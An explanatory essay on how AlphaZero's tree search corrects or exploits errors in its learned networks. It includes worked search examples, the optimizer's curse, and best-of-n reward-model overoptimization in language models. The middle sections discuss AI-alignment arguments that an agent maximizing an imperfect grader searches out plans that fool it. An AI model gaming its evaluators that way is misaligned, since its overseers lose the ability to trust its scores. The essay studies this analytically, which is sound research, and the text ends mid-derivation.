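# Why tree search corrects the errors of AlphaZero's networks, and where it fails to

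## How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero is a board-game program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented in 2017. Given only the rules, it learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, and reached a superhuman level in all three within a day of training. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever occupies or surrounds more of the board at the end wins.

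AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search. The network is a large mathematical function, fitted to data, that takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is winning. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), explores possible continuations and applies the network to the positions it reaches.

Search makes these programs far stronger, which is a little surprising. The network's scores are often wrong, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. A search that looks at thousands or millions of positions has many chances to pick an overrated one. Yet *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) reports that AlphaZero's immediate predecessor had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it simply played the network's preferred move and 5,185 when it searched. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means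 winning about three games in four. Search doesn't fix everything, though, because there are known ways to beat superhuman Go programs even when they search many positions. Both the improvement and the remaining weaknesses depend on the details of the search procedure.

### The programs

AlphaZero descends from AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, also plays only Go but learned without human games. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

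A couple of months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero as a more general form of AlphaGo Zero that could play other games. In 100-game matches at a minute per move, it lost no games to the champion chess program Stockfish and eight to the champion shogi program Elmo. The method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

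Other programmers then built open-source versions of the method. Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish, started Leela Chess Zero by adapting Gian-Carlo Pascutto's Go program Leela Zero, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. Volunteers donate the computing time for its training. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) report in *On the Road to Perfection?* that by 2020 the program had passed AlphaZero's published strength in chess.

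KataGo is a Go program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how it keeps AlphaZero's basic method but trains with much less computation. After 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, using about a fiftieth of the computation. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) targeted it, and most Go players now train against it, the AI researcher Eric Jang said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Much of the evidence about how such programs go wrong comes from KataGo and Leela Chess Zero, because anyone can download them.

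The DeepMind series, KataGo and Leela Chess Zero all use nearly the same search. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) treats the search in the whole DeepMind series as a single algorithm, and the other two programs change only its details.

### The two networks

The *policy network* takes a position and gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing. The *value network* estimates how the game will end from that position for the player whose turn it is, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with a draw at 0. In a game without draws, a value of 0.2 means a 60% chance of winning.

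The original AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks. From AlphaGo Zero on, the policy and value are two outputs of one network, which does most of its computing in shared layers before it splits. The terms "policy network" and "value network" are still convenient because the search uses the two outputs for different purposes.

For Go, the input to AlphaGo Zero's network is a stack of 19-by-19 grids that mark where each side's stones are now and where they were over the previous seven moves, plus a grid that shows whose turn it is. The policy output has 362 entries, one for each point on the board and one for passing. In AlphaZero's chess version, the policy output has 4,672 entries, enough for any move a piece could make from any square. Most of those moves are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest.

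The network makes one fixed calculation per position and explores no continuations. The *raw network*, the player that scored 3,055 above, stops there and plays the move with the highest probability.

Both networks learn from games that the program plays against itself. The policy network learns to imitate the search's choices, and the value network learns to predict who won.

### One pass of the search

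The search builds a tree. At its root is the position on the board, each branch is a move, and each branch leads to the position after that move. For every move in the tree the program stores three numbers:

- the *prior*, which is the probability the policy network gave the move before any searching;
- the number of *visits*, which counts how many passes of the search have gone through the move;
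- the *search value*, written Q, which is the average of all the evaluations those passes brought back.

The tree starts out as a bare root and grows by one position per pass. A pass goes like this.

1. **Descend.** Starting at the root, the program picks a move by the selection rule explained below, steps to the resulting position, applies the rule again there, and continues until it steps off the edge of the tree.
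2. **Add a leaf.** It adds the new position to the tree.
3. **Evaluate.** It runs the network once on the new position. The policy output supplies the priors for the moves available there, and the value output supplies a single number for the position.
4. **Carry the value back up.** It retraces its path to the root. At every move along the way it adds one to the visits and works the new value into the average.

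In step 4, the value has to change sign at each level on the way up. This is because the players alternate, the value network always gives its estimate from the viewpoint of the player to move, and a gain for one player is an equal loss for the other. Suppose a pass ends in a position where it is Black's turn and the network returns −0.4. The pass records +0.4 for the White move that led there, −0.4 for the Black move before it, and so on up to the root. Each move's Q is therefore an average from the viewpoint of the player who makes that move.

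This lets the program use one rule throughout the tree. At its own turns it looks for moves that are good for itself, and at the opponent's turns it flips the signs and looks for moves that are good for the opponent. The search uses its own two networks to choose moves for both sides and has no model of the particular opponent it is playing.

The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs, which evaluated a leaf by playing random moves from it to the end of the game and seeing who won. AlphaGo Zero replaced these random games with the value network's evaluation of the leaf.

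The number of passes varies a lot. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 for each move of its training games, and AlphaZero made 800. In its chess matches, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, or nearly five million a minute. Stockfish searched 70 million a second, so AlphaZero's search was small and selective for a chess program. After each move, the program keeps the part of the tree that is still relevant and discards the rest.

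### The selection rule

At each position x on the way down, the program computes a score for every legal move a and follows the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(x,a) + c · prior(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + visits of a)

Q(x,a) is the search value of the move, so the first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move gets more visits, which appear in the denominator. "Total visits" is the sum over all the moves available at x. It grows whichever move the search picks, so a move's bonus rises while the search picks other moves. The constant c sets the bonus's weight relative to Q; Wu uses 1.1 in KataGo.

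If every move had the same Q, the rule would always pick the move with the largest ratio of prior to (1 + visits), and the visits would end up roughly in proportion to the priors, as Wu notes. So when the evaluations don't distinguish between moves, the search follows the policy network.

When Q differs between moves, that difference gradually outweighs the bonus. For example, with c set to 1, a move with a prior of 0.1 that keeps getting a tenth of the visits has a bonus of about 0.09 after 100 total visits and about 0.01 after 10,000. By then, even a small difference in Q can exceed the bonus.

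If the policy network gives a move a prior of one in a thousand, and the move is still untried, its bonus is only 0.03 after 800 visits to its rivals. The bonus takes 250,000 visits to reach 0.5. Because it has no upper limit, the rule eventually tries every move, but this can take far more visits than any actual search makes.

### Five passes by hand

Suppose the player to move has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let c be 1. Untried moves have a Q of 0, as in AlphaGo Zero. The values in the last column are invented and are from the viewpoint of the player at the root. The other entries follow from the rule.

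| Before pass | A: visits / Q / score | B: visits / Q / score | C: visits / Q / score | Move followed | Value brought back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | A | +0.20 |
| 2 | 1 / 0.20 / 0.50 | 0 / 0 / 0.30 | 0 / 0 / 0.10 | A | −0.40 |
| 3 | 2 / −0.10 / 0.18 | 0 / 0 / 0.42 | 0 / 0 / 0.14 | B | +0.30 |
| 4 | 2 / −0.10 / 0.25 | 1 / 0.30 / 0.56 | 0 / 0 / 0.17 | B | +0.10 |
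| 5 | 2 / −0.10 / 0.30 | 2 / 0.20 / 0.40 | 0 / 0 / 0.20 | B | +0.30 |
| 6 | 2 / −0.10 / 0.35 | 3 / 0.23 / 0.40 | 0 / 0 / 0.22 | | |

Before pass 1 there are no visits, so the bonus is zero for every move and all three tie. The tie goes to A, which has the highest prior. The position after A becomes the first leaf. It's the opponent's turn there, so the value network's output of −0.20 is +0.20 for the player at the root.

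On pass 2, A scores 0.20 + 0.6 × 1 / 2 = 0.50, which is again the highest score. The position after A is already in the tree, so the pass goes one step further, to the opponent's most likely reply. The network returns −0.40 for the resulting position. The root player is to move there, so A's value for this pass is also −0.40, and its average drops to −0.10.

That is enough to send pass 3 to B, whose score rose to 0.3 × √2 = 0.42 while it was unvisited. B's first evaluation is good, but pass 4 follows B to the opponent's most likely reply and returns a lower value of +0.10.

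Pass 5 follows B again, then uses the same rule to choose the opponent's reply. In this example, the opponent has two main replies. The one tried in pass 4 has a prior of 0.5, one visit and a value of −0.10 for the opponent, so it scores −0.10 + 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.15. The other has a prior of 0.4 and no visits, so it scores 0.40. The pass therefore follows the untried reply, and the network evaluates the resulting position at +0.30 for the root player.

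C hasn't had a visit yet. Its score has risen from 0.10 to 0.22 purely because the others were getting all the attention.

Real searches look much the same at this scale. *Exploring LZ's search algorithm*, by a Go player who writes as xela, traces Leela Zero's first hundred passes in a position with Black to move. The policy network gave 45% to the point P18 and 29% to P2. All moves tied on the first pass, and the prior broke the tie in favour of P18. Leela Zero measures values as winning chances between 0 and 1, so when the network gave White a 0.30 chance after P18, the search subtracted that from 1 and credited Black with 0.70. On the second pass P18 scored 0.78, of which 0.08 was bonus, and P2 scored 0.38. P2's bonus then grew until its score overtook P18's at around the fourteenth pass. The first five passes to try a White reply to P18 all tried the same one. When that reply turned out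 badly for White, the search switched to another, which took 79 of the hundred passes.

Where AlphaGo Zero gives an untried move a Q of 0, Leela Zero and KataGo use the value of the position the move is played from, minus a penalty that grows with the combined prior of the moves already tried. With Wu's settings for match play and an average value of 0.10 at the root of the example, C would start pass 6 with a Q of about −0.09. The penalty usually makes the tree narrower and deeper because it delays a new move's first visit.

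### What the program knows exactly

The networks can make mistakes, but the program also contains the exact rules of the game. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero's search uses these rules to work out the position that follows from each move, to detect when a game is over, and to score a finished game. A move in the tree therefore always leads to the same position as it would on a real board.

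When a pass reaches a position where the game has ended, the program uses the actual result (−1, 0 or +1) instead of the value network's estimate and carries it up the tree in the usual way. If pass 5 in the example had reached a checkmate against the root player, it would have returned −1 instead of +0.30, and B's average would have become (0.30 + 0.10 − 1) / 3 = −0.20. The true result has the same weight in that average as any other evaluation. At any leaf where the game is still going, the program has only the value network's estimate.

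### The move it plays

After the last pass in match play, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero choose the move at the root with the most visits. In training games they often pick at random, in proportion to the visits, so that the games vary. The move with the most visits usually also has the highest Q, because the rule keeps sending passes to moves with a high Q. But if a single late visit to C had returned +0.50, C would have the highest Q of the three and the program would still play B. This matters for how the program handles a move that the value network overrates.

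If the search in the example stopped after five passes, it would play B, which has three visits to A's two. The raw network would have played A. The table doesn't show which move is better, because every Q is an average of the value network's own estimates.

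## What it means for search to correct or exploit an error

After five passes in the example above, the program would play B, while the raw network would have played A. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the *true result* of each move, which is how the game would end if both sides played perfectly from then on. The true result is on the same scale as the value network's output, but the rules alone determine it.

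If move A leads to a draw and move B to a win, search improves the choice by switching from A to B. If B leads to a loss instead, the switch makes the choice worse, and search made it because the value network gave high scores to lost positions. If A and B both lose and only C would have drawn, search has replaced one losing move with another.

The three outcomes are:

- *error correction*, where search makes the chosen move better, by the true result, than the raw network's choice;
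- *error exploitation*, where search picks a move because the evaluator overrates it, so the estimate rises while the true result gets worse;
- *uncorrected error*, where the networks make a mistake that search neither removes nor makes worse.

The "evaluator" is whatever function scores the options. In AlphaZero it is the value network.

### Two measurements

We can distinguish these outcomes by measuring two quantities at different amounts of search. The first is the true result of the chosen move. The second is the search's estimate of that result (the move's Q) minus the result itself. A positive difference means that the search overrates the move.

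In the example, the program would play A after one pass, with a Q of 0.20, and B after five passes, with a Q of 0.23. The measurements then depend on what the moves are really worth:

| Outcome | True results of A, B and C | True result of chosen move, after 1 and 5 passes | Gap, after 1 and 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0, +1, 0 | 0, then +1 | +0.20, then −0.77 |
| Exploitation | 0, −1, 0 | 0, then −1 | +0.20, then +1.23 |
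| Uncorrected error | −1, −1, 0 | −1, then −1 | +1.20, then +1.23 |

Neither measurement is enough by itself. If a value network rates every move 0.3 too high, the gap is always 0.3, but the moves are still ranked correctly and the program loses nothing. Search can also make a choice worse without any overrating. Suppose move A wins, but the value network underrates the positions after it, and search switches from A to B, which it correctly rates as a draw. The true result drops from +1 to 0, but the gap for B is zero, so this isn't exploitation.

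The true result of a position is hard to find out. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) uses two games that have exact answers. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four of their own, and computers have worked out the result of every position. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular chocolate bar, and whoever has to eat the poisoned corner square loses. Each Chomp position has a Grundy number, which is zero exactly when the player to move is in a losing position. Kong and colleagues point out that a program can play at a superhuman level without playing perfectly, and that games like these make the difference visible.

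Nobody knows the exact value of most positions in chess or Go, so researchers usually measure winning rates instead. For example, AlphaGo Zero had a higher Elo rating with search than without it. This shows that correction far outweighed any exploitation over whole games against the opponents in that test, but it doesn't show that exploitation never happened, because a search that corrects ten mistakes and introduces one will still win more games.

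### The optimizer's curse

The main reason to expect search to exploit errors is the *optimizer's curse*, in which the option with the highest noisy estimate tends to be overestimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named it in 2006.

Suppose two moves are equally good, and the estimate for each is independently off by either +0.1 or −0.1, with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the program picks the move with the higher estimate, and that estimate is too high unless both are too low. It is therefore too high three times in four, for an average error of +0.05. With ten equally good moves, the chance that all ten estimates are too low is 1 in 1,024, so the chosen move is almost always overrated by 0.1.

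The calculation is similar when the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation s. Write Φ(x) for the chance that a single error is below x standard deviations. If the errors are independent, the chance that all n of them are below that point is Φ(x)ⁿ. This is the distribution of the largest error, and its average is

average overrating of the winner = s · ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

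where φ is the height of the bell curve at x. The result is about 1.54s for 10 options, 2.51s for 100 and 3.24s for 1,000. It keeps growing, but slowly: a million options give about 4.9s.

So far all the options have been equally good, so overrating one does no harm. Now suppose their true values also vary, with standard deviation t. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²), and on average a fraction t²/(t² + s²) of an option's lead in the estimates is real. If t and s are both 1, the best-looking of 100 options has an average estimate of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77, so half of its apparent advantage is noise. It is still the best choice available. Adding more options increases both the gap between its estimate and its true value and the true value itself, which averages 2.29 with 1,000 options.

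The curse causes exploitation only if something else also goes wrong. The simplest possibility is that the evaluator is much less reliable about some moves than others. Suppose one sound move has a true value of 0.3, which the evaluator estimates exactly. All the other moves have a true value of −0.5, but the evaluator's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.3. The program plays the move with the highest estimate.

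| Bad moves examined | Chance that a bad move wins | Average estimate of chosen move | Average true value of chosen move | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 32% | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 0.47 | −0.48 | 0.95 |

This is exploitation by both measurements. As the program examines more bad moves, the estimated value of the move it chooses rises while the move's true value falls. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a reasonable starting guess, and to pull unreliable estimates further. That would work here if the program had a way to identify the unreliable estimates, but AlphaZero's value network returns a single number with no indication of its reliability.

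### Where a game tree differs

These calculations treat the options as a flat list in which each gets one estimate. A game tree breaks nearly every assumption behind them.

In many positions, a few moves preserve a win or draw and the rest give it up. The difference in value between them is large, so a small error in the network's evaluation can't reverse their order.

The errors are also correlated, because the same network evaluates every position and positions a move or two apart share most of their pieces or stones. If the network misjudges a group of stones that is present after every available move, all the estimates shift together and the error has little effect on the choice. But if it misjudges all the positions after one particular move in the same way, looking at more of those positions won't expose the error.

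The errors also vary in size. Their size is limited because values stay between −1 and +1, and they are likely to be smaller in positions like the ones the network trained on.

The biggest difference between searching a game tree and picking from a flat list is that an opponent also chooses, so the search doesn't simply accumulate overestimates. Suppose a player has ten moves, the opponent has ten replies to each, and all the resulting positions are equally good. If the search assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that looks best for the opponent, it selects for errors that favour the opponent and scores each of the player's moves about 1.54s too low. Picking the highest of those ten scores recovers some of the loss, but the final estimate is still about 0.7s too low. With a third layer, in which the player chooses again, the estimate is too high.

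AlphaZero makes more than one estimate per move. Its selection rule favours moves that look good, so an overrated move gets more visits, and those visits might reveal the mistake.

### The argument that maximizers look for mistakes

An argument from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, takes the optimizer's curse much further. It concerns agents with two parts: an actor that comes up with plans, and a grader that scores them. Suppose people want the agent to make diamonds, so the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. The argument has four premises:

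1. The actor's main goal is to find the plan with the highest grade. It has no separate interest in diamonds.
2. The grader is imperfect, and gives some plans a grade far above their real worth.
3. The number of possible plans multiplies with every extra step, so the set of plans is enormous. Somewhere in it are bad plans with higher grades than any good plan.
4. A more capable actor finds higher grades, whatever the reason for them.

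A more capable actor is therefore more likely to end up with a plan that fools the grader, because it is in effect searching for the grader's mistakes. A simple goal doesn't help, since the errors are in the grader. An agent that maximizes a prediction of how many flowers it will plant has the same problem.

The argument applies only to agents whose goal is the grade itself. Someone who thinks of three ways to spend a Saturday and picks the one that sounds best also uses a grade, but doesn't search every conceivable Saturday for the one that would produce the strongest feeling of approval. With so few options, the curse does little harm. The argument also doesn't require the agent to tamper with anything, since the grader can be a fixed mathematical function.

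People who accept the argument aren't satisfied by the obvious repairs. A smarter grader still makes mistakes, and it faces a smarter actor. A committee of graders is harder to fool, but some plans will fool all of them. Choosing at random from the top 1% of plans, a method called quantilization, avoids the most extreme errors, but it gives up much of the benefit of searching and needs a trustworthy set of plans to draw from.

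The argument applies only partly to AlphaZero, where the search is the actor, the value network is the grader, and each line of play is a plan. Premise 2 holds. Premise 3 is weaker than in the diamond case, because every plan is a sequence of legal moves and the opponent picks half of the moves. Premise 1 holds only in part, because the search averages many grades for each move and then plays the most visited one.

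### Objections

One objection is that the curse concerns overestimation, and an overestimated choice can still be the right one. The calculation with equal noise supports this. Defenders of the argument can answer that noise is rarely equal, because a model fitted to data tends to be accurate near that data and can be very wrong far from it. Correcting for this would mean discounting high scores far from the data, which in practice keeps the agent close to what it was trained on.

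Another objection is that systems that plan usually beat systems that don't, so the advice not to search for high-scoring plans is useful only if there is another way to get the same benefits. The usual answer is that sensible planners consider only a few promising ideas and avoid lines of thought that are likely to mislead them. But they still choose the idea that looks best, and people regularly talk themselves into bad ideas this way. AlphaZero doesn't avoid misleading lines in any case, because its selection rule treats a high score the same way whether it comes from a good position or a mistake.

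Some critics think the argument works only against a crude, fixed grader. They think a better one could consider how a plan was produced and keep learning from plans that turned out badly. AlphaZero's value network learns from the results of games that the search played, so training tends to fix mistakes that lose games, but not mistakes that never come up in training.

The objection most relevant to AlphaZero is that a search can start from a model of which plans are plausible. One way to formalize this is to choose a distribution over moves that makes the average score high, while charging a penalty for departing from the prior. If the penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, the best distribution is

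probability(a) ∝ prior(a) · exp(score(a)/λ).

With λ at 0.1, a move with a prior of 0.001 needs a score 0.64 higher than a move with a prior of 0.6 to be equally likely. This strongly protects against low-prior moves with inflated scores. AlphaZero's exploration bonus gives similar protection in a small search, but it also makes the search overlook good moves with low priors.

### The network as a cache

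The opposite view of AlphaZero is that the network's mistakes hardly matter, because search will eventually remove them. This view came up in a dispute over *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), an essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner ("x-risk" means existential risk). Turner criticizes the common assumption that reinforcement learning, which trains a system with numerical rewards, produces systems that try to get reward. Turner argues that in most modern methods, reward only controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and that nobody has yet trained a system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward.

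AlphaZero is a difficult case for this claim because it uses its reward, the result of the game, both in training the networks and in the search itself, whenever a pass reaches the end of a game.

The argument that AlphaZero is a true reward maximizer rests on its search, which uses an exact model of the game. If the search runs long enough, its tree grows to include every continuation, and every line ends in a real win, loss or draw, so the network's estimates no longer matter. On this view, the network is only a cache, a store of answers that speeds up the search without changing what it calculates.

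Go programs based on MCTS clearly play to win rather than to maximize their margin. When they're ahead, they give up territory to make the win safer, and when they're behind, they take big risks. Supporters cite this as evidence that search cancels out the network's errors, but it doesn't show that, because a value network that has learned to predict wins would favour the same moves with little or no search.

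The main reply is that AlphaZero never comes close to running the complete search. Nearly all the numbers in its tree come from the network, which plays well even without searching. On this view, the program in practice pursues whatever the network has learned to score highly.

The value network is also only loosely a "cache". A cache returns answers computed earlier, but the network mostly generalizes from other positions to estimate the value of ones it has never seen.

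### In the limit, and within a budget

The claim about unlimited search is correct. The program runs the network only once per position, and if a game has to end, the complete tree below a move contains a finite number M of unfinished positions. After M network evaluations, every further pass ends in a real result. Each evaluation can be wrong by at most 2, the distance from −1 to +1. So after N visits to the move, the network's errors can shift its average by at most 2M/N, which goes to zero as N grows.

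The average must also converge to the result of good play, so inferior moves must get a shrinking share of the visits. The selection rule does this because the lower a move's Q, the larger the bonus it needs to get another visit. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT, an older search rule of the same family, finds the best move in the limit.

However, M is enormous. With 30 legal moves at each turn and a game of 80 turns, the complete tree has about 10¹¹⁸ positions. Until N is larger than M, the bound of 2M/N is useless. AlphaZero's 800 passes per training move are too few to cover all 900 positions two turns ahead. The five million positions it searches in a minute of match play would cover every line four turns ahead, but not five. The program can search deeper only by ignoring most moves, and it relies on its networks to decide which ones.

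At a realistic budget, search can help only if the positions it reaches are easier to judge than the starting position, or if the evaluator's errors on them cancel out. This often happens, but it isn't guaranteed. Suppose the opponent has two replies to a move, and the evaluator mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, 10% of the time. Suppose also that the errors are independent and that the search expects the opponent to choose the reply the evaluator rates as better for the opponent.

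- If both replies defeat the move, the search wrongly approves it only when it misjudges both of them, which happens 1% of the time.
- If just one reply defeats it, the search has to misjudge that reply and get the other right, which happens 9% of the time.
- If the move is good and neither reply defeats it, one misjudgement is enough to reject it, so the search gets it wrong 19% of the time.

Looking one turn further ahead cut the error rate to a tenth in one case and nearly doubled it in another. Around 1980, computer scientists found artificial games in which such increases accumulate, so that searching deeper leads to worse choices, and called this *lookahead pathology*. Correlated errors also reduce the improvement in the first case. If the evaluator always misjudges both replies together, the error rate rises from 1% back to 10%.

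The cache argument therefore holds for a search that nobody can run, and the argument about maximizers leaves out the evidence that a real search collects. Whether a search of 800 visits, or five million, corrects the network's errors or exploits them depends on what kind of errors they are.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Part of the disagreement about AlphaZero comes from treating it as one kind of system when it combines two. *Direct optimization* works out an answer to the problem at hand when the problem comes up. Given a situation x, it compares the available actions and picks

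a* = the action a with the highest score(a, x).

*Amortized optimization* does the work in advance. It collects many situations with good answers, and fits a function f to them by adjusting the function's parameters w:

w* = the parameters w that minimize the total error of f(xᵢ; w) against the known answers aᵢ.

From then on, answering a new problem takes a single evaluation of f. The word comes from accounting, and here it means that the large amount of computation used in training is spread over all the later uses.

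The two methods fail in different ways. A direct optimizer improves with more computing time, and with enough of it can arrive at actions unlike any it has taken before. Extra time doesn't change an amortized optimizer's answer, which is only as good as its ability to generalize from its training data.

AlphaZero's policy and value networks are amortized optimizers, and the tree search they guide is a direct optimizer, so it is hard to separate how much search and learning each contribute to its playing strength. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, the Elo formula gives the raw network about one win in 200,000 games against the full program. This gap can't be credited to direct optimization alone, because the full program's search depended on the same network at almost every step.

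The mixture explains why more search fixes some mistakes and leaves others alone. If the raw network misses a capture two moves away, a few hundred visits will probably find it, because the value network can evaluate the position correctly once the capture is on the board. But if the value network still misjudges that position, extra visits will only repeat the error. The direct part can also go beyond the program's usual play and so reach positions unlike those in the training data, where the amortized part is least reliable.

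### Exploitation measured in language models

Exploitation is easier to measure outside board games. A *reward model* is a network that scores a language model's answers, usually after training on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. It can be used for *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. The answers form a flat list of options with one estimate each, as in the simple version of the optimizer's curse.

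In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as n grows. They couldn't ask people to judge so many answers, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true scores. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's judgements and used a proxy to pick the answers, which let them record both the proxy's estimate and the true score of every choice.

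They expressed the amount of selection as a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n, that divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.2 for 10 answers and 2.4 for 1,000. The proxy's score kept rising with more selection. The gain in the true score followed the formula

true gain = d · (α − β · d),

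with α and β depending on the proxy. It rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls. If the formula continues to hold, the gain is gone at d = α/β, and beyond that the selected answers are worse than ones picked at random. Larger proxies gave better results before the decline set in.

The formula fits the earlier calculations well. If the noise were equal and normally distributed, the winner's true value would grow roughly in proportion to d, which corresponds to the α term alone. The β term is the additional damage from errors that are worst among the highest-scoring answers. By both measurements, search corrects errors up to the peak and exploits them after it.

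Best-of-n doesn't build a tree, so it's further from AlphaZero than methods that search through partial solutions. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Fei Yu, Yingru Li and Benyou Wang, 2025) tested such methods. A language model wrote solutions to mathematics problems step by step, while a *verifier*, a learned network much like a value network, scored the unfinished solutions. These scores determined which solutions the language model continued. With few samples, this worked better than sampling complete solutions independently. The advantage shrank as the number of samples grew, and eventually the guided search did worse.

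Yu, Li and Wang traced the problem to the verifiers, which sometimes ranked wrong partial solutions above right ones until the search had discarded every path to the correct answer. Falling behind independent sampling shows that a learned evaluator can waste much of the benefit of a larger search. It isn't quite proof of exploitation as defined above, since the guided search's own results could still have been improving, only more slowly. Discarding paths adds to the waste, because the search can't return to a correct path even if later evidence favors it. AlphaZero keeps every legal move in its tree, so it can revisit a move that looked bad early.

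## Exact rules and real endings

The exact rules of the game produce every position in AlphaZero's tree and score every finished game. The simplest explanation of why search corrects the networks' mistakes is that it keeps adding these facts, which don't depend on the networks. By contrast, a partial solution to a mathematics problem may contain an invalid step that a learned verifier misses.

The exact rules of the game only partly explain why search corrects the networks' errors, because the rules don't evaluate unfinished positions, and most leaves are unfinished. The value network can misjudge every position in a line even though all of them are legal. Whether the line helps depends on where it ends. If it ends in a finished game, the exact result replaces an estimate. If it ends close to the finish, the position is often easier to judge. If it ends after one player has carried out a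 threat, the network no longer has to predict that threat.

### A capture that loses

Suppose that in a chess position White can either take a pawn with the rook that guards the back row or make a quiet move that leads to exchanges and a draw. Taking the pawn loses by force. Black gives check on the back row, White's only legal reply is to put a knight in the way, and Black takes the knight with checkmate. The value network overrates the capture because White is a pawn up and the mate is still three turns away.

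The table shows what happens if a program looks a fixed number of turns ahead, uses the value network to score the positions where it stops, and assumes each side picks the move with the best score for that side. The scores are invented and are from White's viewpoint.

| Turns ahead | Position reached after the capture | Score of capture | Score of quiet move | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White is a pawn up | +0.50 | +0.15 | Capture |
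| 2 | Black has given check | +0.40 | +0.15 | Capture |
| 3 | White's knight blocks the check | −0.60 | +0.05 | Quiet move |
| 4 | Checkmate | −1 (exact) | +0.02 | Quiet move |

The search changes its choice at three turns, before it reaches the end of the game. The network is no better, but it now has an easier position to evaluate, because mate is one turn away instead of three. The search also uses the rules to find White's legal replies to the check. An evaluator might score the position after the check as if White could escape, but White has only one legal reply, and it loses.

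At four turns, the exact result replaces the network's estimate, so the size of the network's error no longer matters. Meanwhile, the quiet move's score gradually approaches its true value of 0, because the exchanges leave a simpler position.

AlphaZero's search reaches the same conclusion more gradually, because it averages the values it finds instead of taking the last one. If four passes in a row followed this line, the capture's Q would go from +0.50 to +0.45, then +0.10, then −0.18.

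### Limits on each effect

Exact results help only when the search reaches them. In sharp chess positions, checkmate may be a few turns away. A game of Go usually lasts more than 200 turns, so a search from the opening can reach almost no finished games except those where both players pass on a nearly empty board. For most of a Go game, search has to improve on the network's judgement of a position by using its judgements of later positions.

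Positions near the end are easier partly because their training data is less noisy. The value network learns from who won, and later mistakes can hand a won game to the other side. Suppose each pair of turns has a 1% chance of a mistake that changes who is winning. With n pairs left, the side that is winning now goes on to win with probability (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2, which is 95% for five pairs and 68% for fifty. The side that is ahead still wins more often with fifty pairs left, but the network needs many more games to learn from those results. Some positions close to the end are hard anyway, because the win takes a long and exact sequence of moves.

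Playing out a threat helps most when the sequence is short or forced. Go has long forced chases called *ladders*, in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it, sometimes across the whole board. A single stone in the far corner can determine whether the group escapes. Search can find the outcome by playing the chase to its end, but it may have to follow one line for dozens of turns.

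These limits matter more for some mistakes than for others. An *isolated error* is a misjudgement of one position that does not recur in the positions that follow, so a few turns of legal play expose it. A *shared error* recurs in most of the positions that follow. If the network wrongly rates a large group of stones as safe for the next forty turns, the search can correct the error only by following a line of play until the network stops making it or the game ends.

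### A guarantee for exact lookahead

There is a standard mathematical guarantee about how much lookahead improves an evaluator, usually stated for one-player problems with rewards along the way, as in many video games. A *discount factor* γ (gamma) makes each reward count for less the later it arrives. With γ at 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of its full value.

Write V(x) for the largest total of discounted rewards that a player can collect from situation x. Let r(x,a) be the immediate reward for taking action a, and let x′ be the situation that follows. Then V satisfies the *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

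V(x) = max over a of [ r(x,a) + γ · V(x′) ].

The best total reward from the current situation is the immediate reward plus the discounted best total from the next situation, using the action that makes this sum largest.

In practice nobody has V, only an estimate of it, W. Putting W on the right-hand side gives one step of lookahead, which produces a new estimate TW:

TW(x) = max over a of [ r(x,a) + γ · W(x′) ].

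Suppose W is never wrong by more than ε. The reward and the next situation are exact, so the expression in brackets is wrong by at most γε for every action. If every number in a list is off by at most γε, then the largest number in the list is off by at most γε too. So

largest error of TW ≤ γ · largest error of W.

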